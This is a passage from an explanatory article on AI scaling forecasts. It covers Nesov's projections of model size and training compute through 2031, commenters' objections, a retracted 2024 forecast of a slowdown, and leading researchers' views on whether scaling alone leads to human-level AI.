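where t is the time a chip needs to read all of its memory. Nesov wants up to 80 tokens a second and assumes that drafting several tokens at once triples the speed, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass. Nvidia's GB300 chips take 36 milliseconds to read their memory, so the model has to fit in one rack. The newer Rubin chips take 13, so it can use four. At half a byte per parameter, the limit on total parameters rises from 20 trillion with one GB300 rack to 83 trillion with four Rubin racks. Four of the much larger Kyber racks that Nvidia plans would hold 442 trillion.

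He then estimates training compute for 2028, assuming that a leading company has 10 gigawatts and uses 3 of them for three months, at 40% of peak speed and with 8-bit arithmetic. The training run would use about 7.5% of the company's capacity for the year, which is not unusually large by OpenAI's past standards.

| Model of | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens wanted | Passes through 200 trillion unique tokens |
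|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 160 trillion | less than 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 350 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 900 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3,000 trillion | 3.9 |

From 2028, training compute, rather than memory, limits model size. The shortage of text then makes models about four times larger by 2031 than they would be with unlimited text. Customers might still be able to afford them. Nesov guesses that the 2028 model could sell for $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, his example for 2026.

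He estimates how much the extra compute would improve capabilities by comparing it with an equal step in the past. The 2028 model has 15 times the compute of the 2026 model. Using a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token should double the benefit, but repeating text offsets some of this, leaving perhaps 20 times the effective compute. A model with a twentieth of Mythos 5's compute would roughly match the base model that he thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1. He therefore expects the 2028 model to improve on Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 improved on GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale. He compares it to the gap between Mythos 5 and a model halfway between Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.6.

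This comparison is the weakest part of the projection. Mythos 5 presumably also had newer post-training than GPT-5.1, and Nesov doesn't separate its effect from that of pre-training. If better post-training explains much of the gap, more pre-training alone would improve models less than he expects. The compute estimates up to 2028 are better supported, but the one for 2031 assumes that a single company has 40 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That would cost $2 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, the upper figure given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

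Commenters questioned other assumptions. One argued that Nesov should replace the Chinchilla formula with a newer one, called Farseer, in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, making the text shortage worse. Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that he expects the ratio to stay fairly stable, though he admitted this was only a prior belief. The same commenter noted that a token of code lowers the loss less than a token of ordinary language. Another thought that AI companies would have far more power by the end of 2026 than Nesov's 3 to 4 gigawatts. Nesov answered that the higher figure included cloud companies' own servers, which developers can't use for training.

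One commenter passed on a report that Nvidia would delay the Kyber racks. A delay would matter a great deal for 2028, since a model with 240 trillion parameters far exceeds the older racks' limit of 83 trillion. Others suggested that a new design might emerge, such as a model that keeps learning after release. Nesov agrees that such an advance could come at any time and would make the projection irrelevant.

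### The 2024 forecast of a slowdown

In 2024, one forecaster gave a 33% chance that limits on electricity would make the number of chips used in the largest training runs grow much more slowly directly after GPT-5. The forecaster assumed that GPT-5 would use 250,000 chips and GPT-6 would use 2.5 million. GPT-6 would then need a 2.5-gigawatt site, when the largest data centre seemed to use about 0.15 gigawatts. The forecaster later conceded that the claim was probably wrong, because developers could train across several sites. OpenAI and Google did this with GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

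The original claim now looks better than its retraction suggests. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips, and OpenAI says only that Astra used more than 100,000. Total compute grew more than the number of chips because each chip was faster, but that growth may have slowed too. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs of 2026, about a year later, are estimated at 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only 1.6 to 2.8 times as much. The fivefold trend rests mostly on models released before then, because developers have disclosed little about the newer ones.

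Construction may be part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had the computing capacity of about 250,000 H100s from December 2025 until May 2026, which is roughly what 100,000 Blackwell chips provide. If OpenAI trained Astra there in those months, the run may have used all of the site's computing capacity.

Later forecasts predicted a later slowdown or gave other reasons for it. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Second and Ho argued that uncertain returns would make investors expand step by step, and that each tenfold increase in compute would take longer to prepare. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The construction schedule suggests that growth will be uneven, with little increase in the largest sites until late 2027 and then a jump.

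### What another 10 to 100 times might bring

OpenAI's published losses allow a rough estimate of what more pre-training would do. If the lowest possible loss on its code is 0.60, a model at 0.76 can improve by at most 0.16. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 0.71 and a hundred times to about 0.67, provided there is enough text. The range that OpenAI expects to matter next lies between these two estimates.

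Most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near future, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Their view would be undermined if a model with ten times the pre-training compute did no better on a wide range of unrelated tasks, given the same post-training and answers of the same length. It would not be refuted if a company stopped scaling because it ran out of chips or text, although users might not notice the difference between the two cases.

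Ord thinks the loss can keep falling while each tenfold increase in training compute becomes less useful. He would have to reconsider if that experiment produced large gains in everyday work as well as in mathematics and programming.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas. Sutskever goes further and says that the age of scaling ended in 2025 and that research matters more again. Both would have less reason to look for a missing idea if scaling up existing methods produced a model that could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person.

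Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel, and can use those predictions to plan its actions. A robot running one version moved objects it had never seen. LeCun's supporters point out how much experience current systems need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, replies that people may be better only at learning things that matter in the human world. A scaled-up language model that learned to drive from a few dozen hours of practice would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Astra's ability to work out the rules of unfamiliar games is a small step in that direction, but those games are far simpler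 than traffic.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. His example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without studying human games. His view would look much weaker if such systems kept excelling only at tasks a program can score, while language models improved at open-ended work.

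Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however tightly you weave it. He thinks it can recombine what it has stored but can't form truly new ideas unless developers add a system that manipulates concepts explicitly. His company's demonstration, a strong and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, doesn't show this, because Transformer's reporters got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8. To refute Cao, a language model working alone would have to invent a concept that experts found new and useful. OpenAI's mathematical results come closer to that than anything before them, but improving a known bound on prime numbers is still far short of inventing a concept as basic as number.
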